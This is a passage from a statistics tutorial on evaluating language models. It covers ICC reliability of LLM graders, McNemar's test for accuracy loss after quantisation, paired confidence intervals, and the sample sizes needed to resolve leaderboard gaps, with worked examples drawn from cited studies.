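The ICC can also measure repeatability if repeated runs of one model take the place of different graders. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) did this in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, using 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese in which language models played both counsellor and client. Four newer models scored every session three times, and the human ratings were divided among fifteen counselling experts. One of the five scales, each from 1 to 5, rated how well the counsellor encouraged the client to talk about change.

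| Scores on encouraging talk about change | ICC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run of Claude Fable 5, compared with its other runs | 0.96 | 0.91–0.98 |
| One expert, compared with other experts | 0.20 | 0.10–0.39 |
| Mean of fifteen experts | 0.79 | 0.62–0.91 |

The first two values do not show that Fable 5 is a better judge than an expert. If a model overvalues polite wording in every run, that bias adds to the item variance in the ICC, just as a real difference between sessions would. Experts differ in their personal reactions, and those differences count as residual variance.

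For example, Fable 5 had a run-to-run ICC of 0.81 on overall quality, but its scores averaged 1.37 points above the experts'. All four models scored higher than the experts on this scale, by 1.17 to 1.93 points.

The experts' average is an uncertain standard. Each session had only eight to ten expert ratings, so 0.79 applies to a larger panel than any session received. For nine experts, the formula gives about 0.69. Even a grader that matched the experts' shared judgment perfectly would then correlate at only about 0.83 (the square root of 0.69) with their observed average.

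Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients* that statisticians have not agreed on which version of the intraclass correlation suits repeated measurements. Patients may improve or learn the questions between two tests. The choice matters less for an unchanged model with no memory of earlier runs, because there is no reason to expect the second run to be more lenient than the first.

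### Why the ICC falls when items are alike

The ICC compares disagreement with the spread of the items, so the same grading errors produce a lower value when the items are more similar. Suppose that in the two-grader example A gives 4, 5, 6 and 7, and B again gives 2 points more each time. The items are now half as far apart, and the ICC for absolute agreement falls from 0.77 to 0.45. Kappa falls similarly when one verdict dominates.

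In the grading-scale study, the average scores from people and models on the 0–5 scale were closest on MT-Bench, where they differed by 8.5% of the scale. But MT-Bench also had the lowest ICC of the six benchmarks, 0.517. On toxicity, the averages differed by 13.0%, yet the ICC was 0.862. Toxicity ratings probably varied more, since some texts are harmless and others are hateful, whereas most chatbot replies may be of similar quality.

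A low ICC on similar items is still a warning if the purpose is to tell those items apart. If all the replies are good, graders can give scores within half a point of each other and still disagree about which is best. The average error in points is more relevant to an evaluator who only needs to know that the replies are good.

Mixing different tasks has the opposite effect. The panel of six models had a reliability of 0.944 on all 150 items but only 0.573 on the summaries, a contrast that Li and colleagues call a "reliability illusion". A similar effect may have raised the values in the Linux study, where questions were worth between 0.25 and 1.25 points. If the researchers used raw points, as their error figures suggest, some of the item variance comes from differences in these maximum marks, which the graders knew in advance.

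The ICC is undefined when all the scores are identical. Park and Han's three readers gave full marks for spelling to all 24 essays written by a language model. The readers agreed perfectly, but the item variance on those essays alone is zero, so the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0.

### Few graders, wide intervals

Two graders sampled from a larger population give very little information about how much leniency varies in that population. For the example with an ICC(2,1) of 0.77, the standard formula gives a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.98. Adding items barely narrows this interval. If the same four pairs of marks were repeated over 400 items, it would still run from 0.00 to 0.93, because the data would still contain only one difference in leniency, and a third grader might match A or be five points harsher than either.

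This uncertainty disappears if A and B are the only graders of interest. A bootstrap that resamples items, as described earlier for kappa, gives an interval that applies only to these two graders.

A narrow interval can also come from an unrepresentative sample of graders. The Linux instructors' ICC of 0.949 has an interval of 0.941 to 0.955, but all three were experienced and used a detailed rubric refined over several terms. An instructor from another university might therefore agree with them less.

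Having few items also widens the interval. In the counselling study, Claude Opus 4.8 had a run-to-run ICC of 0.33 on one scale, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.63. That scale rated how the counsellor handled arguments against change, which the simulated clients rarely made. The model's scores were nearly all close to 4, so the ICC was low partly because there was little difference to measure.

### Koo and Li's labels

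In 2016 Terry Koo and Mae Li published a widely used guide to the ICC in a chiropractic journal. They call values below 0.50 "poor", 0.50 to 0.75 "moderate", 0.75 to 0.90 "good" and above 0.90 "excellent". Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues use these bands, but the cutoffs differ in other fields. *Intra- and Interday Reliability of Spine Rasterstereography*, a study of back measurements, calls 0.40 to 0.75 "fair or good" and anything higher "excellent".

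The SUBESCO paper credits Koo and Li with another set of cut-offs, at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.75. It then calls its own value of 0.751 "good", which fits Koo and Li's actual bands but not the ones it lists.

Even with one agreed set of bands, the label depends on choices unrelated to how well the graders work. Grader B scores 2 points above grader A on every item in both versions of the example, yet their agreement is "excellent" for consistency, "good" for absolute agreement, and "poor" for absolute agreement when the items are closer in score. Park and Han's readers are "moderate" on organisation individually and "good" as a panel. The interval for one reader, 0.428 to 0.779, covers three of the four bands.

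Liljequist and colleagues advise judging an ICC by its intended use. For an automated grader, this means checking whether the typical error in points is large enough to change a decision. Koo and Li's advice on reporting is more useful than their labels. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* summarises this advice as stating the statistical model, the confidence interval, whether the ICC is for single or averaged scores, and whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement.

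## Has a compressed model become worse? McNemar's test

Agreement coefficients measure how closely two sets of scores match, but they do not show whether one system does better than another. When two systems answer the same questions and each answer is either right or wrong, McNemar's test is the usual way to check for a difference in accuracy.

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses McNemar's test to check whether making a language model cheaper to run has made it less accurate. Most of the methods it examines are forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The compressed model often scores within a point of the original, and the researchers, all at Amazon, wanted to know whether such a small drop is real or noise.

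### Only the disagreements count

Suppose the original model and a compressed version answer the same 200 questions:

| | Compressed: right | Compressed: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: right | 148 | b = 12 | 160 |
| Original: wrong | c = 3 | 37 | 40 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

The original is right on 80% of questions and the compressed model on 75.5%. The difference is:

(148 + 12) ÷ 200 − (148 + 3) ÷ 200 = (12 − 3) ÷ 200 = 4.5 points

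The 148 questions that both models got right add equally to both scores, and the 37 that both got wrong add nothing, so the difference between the scores depends only on the 15 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. These are the discordant pairs, which Kübler's team calls "flips".

If the two models are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other. The 15 flips are then like 15 tosses of a fair coin, and b follows a binomial distribution with b + c tosses and a probability of one half. The chance of 12 or more heads in 15 tosses is:

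(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁵ = 576 ÷ 32,768 = 0.0176

The four numbers on top count the ways to get 12, 13, 14 and 15 heads. Doubling the result allows for an equally lopsided split in the other direction, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.035.

McNemar's original version of 1947 replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve. With a fair coin, b has a mean of (b + c) ÷ 2 and a standard deviation of √(b + c) ÷ 2. The distance of b from its mean, in standard deviations, is therefore (b − c) ÷ √(b + c), and its square is McNemar's statistic:

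χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

McNemar's test statistic here is 81 ÷ 15 = 5.4. If the two models are equally accurate, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives p = 0.020.

### Four p-values from one table

The chi-square p-value is smaller than the exact one because it uses a smooth curve to approximate the distribution of 15 coin tosses. A continuity correction, proposed in 1948, subtracts 1 from the size of b − c before squaring. The statistic becomes 8² ÷ 15 = 4.27, with p = 0.039. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split, 455 ÷ 32,768 = 0.014, from the exact two-sided p-value.

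| Version | Two-sided p for b = 12, c = 3 |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.035 |
| Mid-p | 0.021 |
| Chi-square, uncorrected | 0.020 |
| Chi-square, corrected | 0.039 |

The exact test is stricter than it needs to be. With 15 flips, a split of 11 to 4 gives p = 0.118 and a split of 12 to 3 gives p = 0.035, and no p-value in between is possible. An evaluator who uses a 5% threshold is therefore effectively using a 3.5% one, and will miss some real differences.

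Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version of the test gives a false alarm at the 5% threshold, in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The average rate was 2.0% for the exact test, 1.9% for the corrected chi-square, 3.5% for mid-p and 4.3% for the uncorrected chi-square. The mid-p rate never exceeded 5%. The uncorrected chi-square rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, by at most 0.4 percentage points. Fagerland and colleagues recommend mid-p and the uncorrected chi-square, and advise against ever using the other two.

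Some studies still use the corrected version despite this advice, including *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026). The choice of version can decide whether a small study reports a significant result. *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals* (Fay, 2020) gives an example with 9 and 2 discordant pairs, where p is 0.035 without the correction and 0.070 with it. Evaluators should therefore choose a version before seeing the data. Mid-p is a good default for small samples, and with thousands of flips all four versions give nearly the same p-value.

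### One-sided tests

Kübler and colleagues use the one-sided exact test, which checks only whether the compressed model is worse. Its p-value is the probability of b or more heads, without the doubling, which is 0.018 in the example.

Halving the p-value makes a real drop easier to detect, but it is legitimate only if the evaluator chose the direction before looking at the data. An evaluator who chooses the direction after seeing the data will raise false alarms 10% of the time at a nominal 5% level. A one-sided test also requires that an improvement lead to the same decision as no difference. This is usually true for compression, since a team that wants a cheaper model will adopt it whether its accuracy is unchanged or slightly higher. A choice between two rival models calls for a two-sided test, because either could be better.

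### What pairing saves

Evaluation software commonly prints a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) beside each model's accuracy. It is tempting to combine the two as if the models had answered separate sets of questions. For N questions and accuracies p₁ and p₂, the variance of the difference would then be:

[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ N

But this ignores the pairing, which removes the effect of question difficulty. When the models are equally accurate, the correct variance is the flip rate divided by N.

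Kübler and colleagues work this out for a typical compressed model, with accuracies near 50% and a flip rate near 10%. The formula for separate samples gives a variance of 0.5 ÷ N, and the paired one gives 0.1 ÷ N. The first variance is five times too large, so the standard error is too large by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The factor is also 2.2 in the 200-question example, where treating the two accuracies as independent would give p = 0.28 instead of 0.02, and the evaluator would dismiss the drop as noise.

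### Lossless changes and lossy ones

The study covers Meta's Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.3 70B, and Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters. All three date from 2024 or early 2025, so the sizes of the drops may not carry over to current models. The study uses six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total, on reasoning puzzles, graduate-level science, following instructions, mathematics, general knowledge and long stories. It leaves out mathematics for the 70B model because the software failed to read the model's answers properly and even the uncompressed version scored close to zero.

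They first ran the 8B model again in four ways that should not affect accuracy: with nothing changed, with different serving software, on one graphics processor instead of eight, and on an older type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers still flipped. Computers round numbers at each step of a calculation, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the result, and a tiny change can lead the model to choose a different word. On the instruction-following benchmark, the different serving software lowered accuracy by 0.92 points, more than some of the real losses below, so a fixed cut-off of half a point would have raised a false alarm.

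McNemar's test raised no false alarms on the four changes, and the smallest p-value was 0.56. Four cases are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, but in the paper's simulations, with 1,000 runs per setting, the rate stayed at about 5% or below.

The table shows the results for one of these changes and seven of the thirteen compressed models.

| Model | Change | Right to wrong (b) | Wrong to right (c) | Drop in points | One-sided p |
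|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | None (second run) | 163 | 168 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8-bit floating point | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8-bit cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.000017 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 8-bit cache | 453 | 395 | 0.29 | 0.025 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 8-bit integers | 485 | 362 | 0.61 | 0.000013 |
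| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4-bit weights | 1,454 | 1,235 | 0.87 | 0.000013 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, base version | Pruning | 2,981 | 2,325 | 2.59 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The most instructive case is the 8-bit cache on the 8B model, which leaves the model's weights unchanged but uses fewer bits for the attention calculation and for the intermediate results that the model stores as it reads a text. Accuracy fell from 42.4% to 41.7%. The paired standard error is 0.19 points, so the drop is about four standard errors and p is 1.69 × 10⁻⁵. With the formula for separate samples, the standard error would be 0.44 points and the one-sided p about 0.04, which is weak evidence at best.

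Kübler and colleagues compare the test with two rules of thumb from an earlier paper, which count a model as degraded if accuracy drops by more than 2 points or if at least 5% of answers flip. The first rule would catch only one loss in the table, the one from pruning. The second would flag the 8B model in 8-bit floating point, where 8.7% of answers flipped with almost no net loss in accuracy, and miss the 70B model in 8-bit integers, where only 4.2% flipped but accuracy fell by 0.61 points.

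A significant result does not show what caused the drop. The 70B model with 4-bit weights lost 39 points, with a p-value of effectively zero. But the loss was much smaller when the researchers ran the same compressed model in other software, so they suspect a bug in the original serving software.

### Combining several benchmarks

With six benchmarks there are six pairs of b and c. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to turn them into one p-value:

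- The pooled test adds up all the b's and all the c's and treats them as one large benchmark. The p-values in the table come from this test.
- The max drop test calculates (b − c) ÷ √(b + c) for each benchmark and takes the largest value. It then simulates fair coin tosses for all six benchmarks many times. The p-value is the share of simulations whose largest value is at least as high as the real one. (The paper's text has this inequality the wrong way round, but its algorithm is correct.)
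- Fisher's method runs the exact test on each benchmark, adds up the natural logarithms of the p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. If no benchmark has changed, the result follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom per benchmark.

In simulations, the pooled test was best at detecting a small loss spread over all benchmarks, and the max drop test was best at detecting a loss confined to one. Fisher's method ranked between them. For the 8-bit cache on the 8B model, all three p-values are below 0.001, although the loss is uneven. Mathematics and general knowledge account for 187 of the 199 net lost answers, two benchmarks did not change, and the long-story benchmark improved slightly.

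The researchers count a model as degraded if any of the three p-values is below 5%. This rule could raise false alarms up to 15% of the time, though the simulated rate was lower. The risk of false alarms affects the headline claim that the method can confidently detect drops as small as 0.3 points. That claim refers to the 8-bit cache on the 70B model, where the p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. Dividing the 5% threshold by three, to allow for three tests, would leave none of them significant. The evidence for this drop is suggestive, and much weaker than for the same change on the 8B model.

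The same rule flags the 8B model with 8-bit weights, which the paper's discussion does not mention. Its overall drop is only 0.11 points (pooled p = 0.21), but the other two p-values are about 0.013. The main reason is the science benchmark, where 17 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right.

Pooling also weights each benchmark by its number of questions, which is 12,032 for general knowledge and 541 for instruction following. If all six benchmarks counted equally, as in many leaderboard averages, the 8-bit cache would lower the 8B model's score by 0.42 points instead of 0.79.

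Weighting the six tasks equally would reverse the result for the pruned model. Its developers set half of its parameters to zero and then trained it further. It lost 6.3 points in mathematics and 3.5 in general knowledge but gained 8.1 on long stories and 5.4 in instruction following. The pooled score falls by 2.6 points, with a p-value near zero, but the plain average of the six scores rises by 0.4 points. Which average matters depends on what the model is for, not on the p-value. The pruned model is much worse for a company that needs mathematics, though it may be better for one that needs instruction following.

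### The accuracy difference and its interval

A p-value also does not show how large a drop is. Suppose the 12 and 3 discordant pairs came from 2,000 questions instead of 200, with the original still right on 80%.

| | 200 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact two-sided p | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Odds ratio, b ÷ c | 4 | 4 |
| Cohen's g, b ÷ (b + c) − 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy difference | 4.5 points | 0.45 points |
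| 95% interval (Newcombe) | 0.6 to 8.5 points | 0.05 to 0.86 points |

The p-value, the odds ratio and Cohen's g use only b and c, so they are the same in both columns. But a loss of 4.5 points may rule a model out, while a loss of 0.45 points may be acceptable if compression halves the running costs. The main number to report is therefore the accuracy difference, with an interval that accounts for the pairing.

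The simplest such interval, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where:

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² ÷ N] ÷ N

For 200 questions, this is 1.9 points, and the interval runs from 0.8 to 8.2 points. The formula works well for large benchmarks. For the 8-bit cache on the 8B model, it gives a drop of 0.42 to 1.16 points.

It is poor for small samples. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, tested ten methods in 9,100 settings with 10 to 100 pairs. The 95% Wald interval contained the true difference only 85% of the time on average. A method that Newcombe proposed, and that needs no special software, averaged 97% and never fell below 90%. It has three steps:

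1. Calculate a Wilson score interval, a standard interval for a single percentage, for each model's accuracy. In the example these are 73.9% to 85.0% for the original and 69.1% to 80.9% for the compressed model.
2. Measure how far each accuracy lies above its lower limit (l₁ and l₂) and below its upper limit (u₁ and u₂). Here l₁ = 6.1, u₁ = 5.0, l₂ = 6.4 and u₂ = 5.4 points.
3. Combine these distances, using the phi coefficient between the two models' outcomes (the correlation for yes-or-no data) to account for the pairing:

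lower limit = difference − √(l₁² − 2φl₁u₂ + u₂²)

upper limit = difference + √(u₁² − 2φu₁l₂ + l₂²)

The method reduces a positive φ slightly, here to 0.776, by subtracting N ÷ 2 from the numerator of its formula. The interval runs from 0.6 to 8.5 points.

A bootstrap is a good alternative, particularly when several results come from the same question. Leelar, Chorasiya and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer*, compared ways of prompting models to write database code. Each of their 304 questions appeared in three wordings and two programming languages. They reported the paired accuracy difference as the main result, along with an exact McNemar test and a bootstrap that resampled questions, keeping all versions of each question together.

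Questions that never flip take compute to run but add no evidence, so Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving them out when testing for degradation. They ran the original 8B model ten times on the general-knowledge benchmark, with some randomness in its answers, and kept the questions whose result changed at least once. These made up a little over half of the benchmark and included 86% to 89% of the flips from two compressed versions. Shortening the benchmark this way is sensible for routine checks, but the drop in points will look nearly twice as large, so it is not comparable with published scores.

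### What the odds ratio adds

An odds ratio of 4 means that when only one of the two models is right, it is the original four times as often as the compressed one. It does not mean that the original is four times as likely to be right overall, since its accuracy is 80% and the compressed model's is 75.5%. Fay shows that b ÷ c estimates the factor by which switching models multiplies the odds of a right answer on a given question, assuming that this factor is the same for every question.

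The odds ratio is useful because easy questions don't dilute it. If one benchmark has many questions that every model answers correctly and another has few, the same compression will lower the score less on the first, but the odds ratios may be similar. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports the odds ratio with a confidence interval alongside McNemar's test.

To get an exact interval for the odds ratio, we can convert the exact binomial interval for b ÷ (b + c). With 12 of 15 flips against the compressed model, the interval for that share is 0.519 to 0.957. Dividing each limit p by 1 − p gives an odds ratio between 1.08 and 22. Fifteen flips are enough to suggest that the original is better, but too few to estimate precisely how lopsided the flips would be in a larger sample.

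Cohen's g contains the same information as the odds ratio, on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, so there is no need to report both. Jacob Cohen called a g of 0.05 small and 0.25 large. For the 8-bit cache on the 8B model, g is only 0.04 and the odds ratio 1.19, because about 54% of the flips were losses and 46% gains. The p-value is tiny only because there were 2,283 flips.

All these measures count every flip equally. If the 12 newly wrong answers contained minor slips and the 3 newly right ones replaced dangerous medical advice, the compressed model could be the better choice despite its lower accuracy.

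### When one count is zero

Large losses can leave c at zero. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested how well compressed models use software tools in Polish. Of 67 tasks, a 7B model completed 24 with 4-bit weights but failed them with 2-bit weights, and the reverse never happened. The test still works as usual, with p below 0.0001, but the odds ratio would require dividing 24 by zero.

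A common fix is to add 0.5 to both counts, which gives an odds ratio of 49. Adding 1 would give 25, so the result depends mostly on an arbitrary constant. It is better to report the lower limit of the exact interval, which for b flips in one direction and none in the other is:

q ÷ (1 − q), where q = 0.025^(1/b)

Here the odds ratio is at least 6. The accuracy difference, which needs no such adjustment, is 35.8 points, with a Newcombe interval from 23 to 47.

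If both counts are zero, there is no evidence of a difference, but the true difference may not be zero. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (Gwozdz and Both, 2025) compared two models on 28 questions about fire safety. When the prompt supplied all the relevant information, both models answered every question correctly, and the published interval for the difference is 0.0 to 0.0 points. The paper attributes its intervals to Newcombe's method, but they match the Wald formula, which always gives a width of zero when no answers differ. Newcombe's method gives −12 to +12 points, which better reflects the uncertainty from a sample of only 28 questions.

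### A large p-value does not show that two models are equal

Kübler and colleagues write that the 8B model in 8-bit floating point raises no accuracy concerns at all. The test found no loss, but the 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.41 points to a drop of 0.32, so it includes the 0.29-point drop that they count as a degradation of the 70B model.

To support a claim that two models are equivalent, an evaluator should declare a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and show that the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within it. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a declared margin or with the answers to individual questions that a reader would need to check the claim.

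*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (Patodiya, 2026) shows how a non-significant difference can still support a decision. On 542 programming tasks, a 3B model with 4-bit weights solved 366 and a 7B model with 2-bit weights solved 363. Only the 3B model solved 48 of the tasks, and only the 7B model solved another 45 (p = 0.84). The 90% interval for the 3B model's score minus the 7B model's runs from −2.4 to +3.5 points, so the 3B model is probably at most 2.4 points worse. The 7B model used about twice as much energy per solved task, so the 3B model is a reasonable choice for anyone who can accept that risk. Patodiya chose a 3-point margin after seeing the data, so readers should judge the interval against their own margin.

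A compressed model can also match the original's accuracy while changing many answers. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models and found that the typical share of changed answers, or flips, was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the accuracy was identical, but in 128 of these the models got different questions right. Flips alone are not evidence of harm, since 1.3% of answers flipped when Kübler's team reran the same model. The flip rate of a rerun is therefore a useful baseline, but a user who depends on particular answers may still care about flips.

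Publishing b and c lets readers calculate everything in this section. To count them, an evaluator has to save the result for every question. In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026) recommend reporting both counts, but they could not run McNemar's test on their own pilot study because they had not kept its individual results. The flip rate also determines how many questions a future test will need.

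### Repeated runs and related questions

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. Evaluators often break this assumption by running each question several times and entering every run as a new pair. Suppose someone runs the 200-question test four times and each model gives the same answers every time. The counts become 48 and 12, and the exact p-value falls from 0.035 to 0.000003, although the extra runs add no information. Kübler and colleagues advise averaging the runs for each question, then using a test for graded scores.

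Different versions of one task cause the same problem. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) compares 500 pairs of runs per model, but they come from only 100 tasks, each with five levels of source information. The paper acknowledges that McNemar's test wrongly treats the five pairs from a task as independent, and also reports how many tasks gained overall and how many lost. Those counts are a useful check because a result that depends on a handful of tasks will look much weaker when each task counts once.

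## How large must a gap on a leaderboard be?

A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on the same benchmark, and neighbouring models are often less than a point apart. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) calculates how many items a paired test would need to detect such gaps reliably. The paper, from a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, covers two versions of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard had closed by March 2025, according to a post on the site by burtenshaw. Its models are now old, so the study is useful for its method but not for choosing a model.

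### The required number of items

The calculation starts from the variance of the paired difference on each item, which is 1, 0 or −1 if answers are simply right or wrong. With accuracies p_A and p_B, and a correlation ρ between the two models' outcomes:

variance of the difference = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2ρ√[p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B)]

Pairing reduces the variance by the last term, which grows with ρ. The standard error of the gap is √(variance/N), where N is the number of items.

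At the 5% threshold, an observed gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. But if the true gap were exactly that large, sampling error would push the observed gap below the threshold half of the time. Power is the probability that a test detects a real gap of a given size. For 80% power, the usual target, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for N gives:

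required items = 7.85 × variance of the difference ÷ gap²

The factor 7.85 is the square of 2.80 when 2.80 is left unrounded. In Kotawala's example, the accuracies are 65% and 60% and ρ is 0.30. The variance is 0.2275 + 0.2400 − 0.1402 = 0.3273, so the test needs 7.85 × 0.3273 ÷ 0.05² = 1,028 items.

The formula also worked on real data. Kotawala took three pairs of models with gaps of 6 to 10 points and drew 1,000 random samples of the required size for each pair. McNemar's test detected the gap in 80% to 83% of the samples.

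### The minimum detectable effect

The number of items is often fixed, so it helps to turn the formula round. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gap that a test has an 80% chance of detecting:

minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × √(variance of the difference ÷ N)

For small gaps, the variance is almost equal to the flip rate (the share of items that only one model gets right), which gives these minimum detectable effects:

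| Items | 5% flip | 10% flip | 30% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.4 points | 6.3 points | 10.8 points |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 4.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points | 1.5 points |

Halving the detectable gap takes four times as many items. Zhuang and colleagues recommend setting the number of items, the highest expected flip rate, the threshold and the power before a run, then comparing the assumed flip rate with the actual one. Their pilot, with 500 items per comparison and an assumed flip rate of 10%, could reliably detect only gaps of at least 4.0 points. None of its 16 observed differences was larger than 3.2 points.

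Published gains can be well below what a test could detect. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, compared ways of answering questions about long videos. With 200 questions, the minimum detectable effect was 8.3 to 10.4 points, while papers in this field report gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions. Lin also drew 20,000 random sets of 200 questions from a full set of 900. The effect on the full set was small, and 35.8% of the random sets reversed its direction. Significant results from so few questions will usually overstate the true gap, because only an unusually large observed gap can reach significance.

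Very small subsets may not support any ranking. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has about 26 items per language. At its stricter 1% threshold and a flip rate of 25%, its formula gives a minimum detectable gap of 34 points. The gap between two systems cannot exceed their flip rate, so no true gap could be detected reliably in this case. *PolyRoute* sensibly does not rank systems by language.

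Severity weights change the variance too. If 10% of items flip and each flip counts one point, the variance is about 0.10. If one flip in ten counts ten points instead, the variance is 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.09. Detecting the same average gap in points then takes about eleven times as many items, because the few severe flips contribute most of the variance.

### Randomness in the answers

Anthropic's guide *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance into the part due to real differences between the models from question to question and the part due to randomness in each model's answers. Running each question several times reduces only the second part.

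In a worked example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. The calculation assumes that each model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between models. Those assumptions imply a variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 in the paper, so the result should be 727 questions. The example also leaves out randomness in the models' answers. If each model answers each question once and is marked right or wrong, the variance is 1/12 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 0.42, and detecting the gap takes about 3,600 questions. With ten runs per question, it takes about 1,000.

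### The missing factor of two

Some sample-size formulas are for separate groups, and it is tempting to adapt them to paired data by multiplying the result by 1 − ρ. Kotawala warns that this shortcut can give half the correct number. It starts from Cohen's h, an effect size for two percentages:

h = 2 arcsin √p_A − 2 arcsin √p_B

For 65% and 60%, h is 0.103 and 7.85 ÷ h² is 736. Multiplying by 0.70 gives 515 items instead of 1,028.

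The arcsine transformation gives each measured accuracy a variance of about 1 ÷ N, so the difference between two has a variance of 2 ÷ N before accounting for pairing. The formula 7.85 ÷ h² includes only one of these variances, so it suits a comparison with a known value, such as testing whether a coin is fair. For two models, we need 2 × 7.85 ÷ h² = 1,471. Multiplying by 0.70 gives 1,030, which is almost exactly right.

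Halving the figure is a real mistake, but someone who uses the two-group functions in G*Power or R's pwr package will not make it. Kotawala reports that these two popular tools return the halved figure, but examples in their tutorials give about twice that. Ford, in *Getting started with the pwr package*, gets 1,565 people per group for 55% against 50%, which matches the doubled formula. In UCLA's *two independent proportions power analysis*, G*Power gives 121 per group for 30% against 15%, where the halved formula would give 60.

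### Results on the two leaderboards

Kotawala calls a gap "unresolved" if the benchmark has fewer items than a test would need to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. This standard is stricter than ordinary significance, because a resolved gap is at least 2.80 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005 or less.

Kotawala took five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the older version of the leaderboard and compared every pair on four benchmarks. Of the 40 comparisons, 11 were unresolved: all seven with gaps of 2 points or less, and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. Every larger gap was resolved.

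Pairing reduced the required number of items by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala describes this as a gain over an unpaired formula by Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula already assumes a paired analysis. The factor is the saving compared with an analysis that ignores the pairing. It is close to 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two models, so ρ was typically about 0.53.

The newer version includes MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The table compares neighbours among its top ten models.

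| Ranks | Gap in points | Flip rate | Exact p | Required items | Required items, grouped by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 3.0% | below 0.0001 | 1,697 | 2,327 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 3.0% | below 0.0001 | 778 | 778 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.4% | 0.13 | 34,092 | 40,660 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 24.5% | below 0.0001 | 433 | 13,621 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 26.0% | below 0.0001 | 5,787 | 39,009 |
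| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 24.0% | 0.87 | 2.7 million | 31 million |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 4.9% | below 0.0001 | 4,628 | 4,628 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 12.2% | 0.008 | 13,086 | 24,632 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | 20.2% | 0.60 | 314,370 | 1.1 million |

Without grouping, four of the nine gaps are unresolved. Of these, only the gap between ranks 8 and 9 is significant at the 5% level.

How large a gap must be depends on how often the two models disagree. The gaps between ranks 2 and 3 and between ranks 5 and 6 are almost the same size, but the second takes seven times as many items to detect because the models at ranks 5 and 6 disagree far more often. The models at ranks 2 and 3 are closely related, so they mostly get the same questions right.

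### A p-value of 0.049 or 0.054

On HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 sentence-completion questions, Google's Gemma 7B led Meta's Llama 3 8B by 0.46 percentage points. Gemma alone was right on 295 questions, and Llama alone on 249. The uncorrected chi-square version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.049 and the exact version gives p = 0.054, so the gap is significant at the 5% level only in the chi-square version.

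The evidence is practically the same under either verdict. If one of Gemma's 295 questions had gone to Llama instead, the chi-square p-value would have been 0.059. The 95% Wald interval for the gap is more informative than either verdict. It runs from just above 0 to 0.91 points, so Gemma's lead is probably less than a point and may be close to nothing.

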